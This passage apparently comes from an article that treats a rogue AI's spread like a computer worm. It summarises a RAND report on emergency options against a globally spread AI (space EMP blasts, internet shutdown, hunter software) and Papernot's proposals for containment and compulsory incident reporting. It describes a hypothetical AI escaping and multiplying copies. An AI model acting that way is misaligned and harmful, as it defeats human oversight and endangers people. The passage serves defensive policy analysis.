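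*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, covers an extreme case in which an AI has spread around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe. It examines what the United States could do quickly and alone. The middle column translates each option into the terms of the worm models.

| Option | Effect in the models | Main objections |
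|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | Raises γ by destroying machines | Covering an area the size of the mainland US strongly would take 50 to 100 explosions; buildings shield equipment; other countries might retaliate |
| Shutting down the internet | Lowers k, leaves γ unchanged | More than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables; enormous harm to people; existing copies keep running |
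| Software that competes with the AI for computing power, or hunts and deletes it | Lowers k or raises γ | Nobody has built it; it might itself get out of control |

Vermeer judged none of the options reliable, though software that hunts the rogue AI seemed more promising than the others. One advantage is that defenders could run it in whole data centres, while a rogue AI might have to scrounge computing power from scattered devices. Welchia, the worm that hunted Blaster, is a discouraging precedent.

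This reasoning concerns a hypothetical case and covers fewer responses than its conclusion might suggest. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as segmenting networks or cutting power to particular data centres, and anything that needs long negotiation with other countries. Most of the measures that raised γ or lowered k in past outbreaks were of the kinds left out. Vermeer mainly recommends preventing such an event and agreeing on a joint response before one happens.

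Papernot's proposals to policymakers also concern the time before an outbreak: keeping new AI models off the internet until their developers understand how they behave, setting international standards for training and containing them, and making it compulsory to report security incidents. Compulsory reports would also help with epidemic modeling, because nobody outside the AI companies can currently estimate how quickly an escaped copy would multiply or how quickly defenders would find it.
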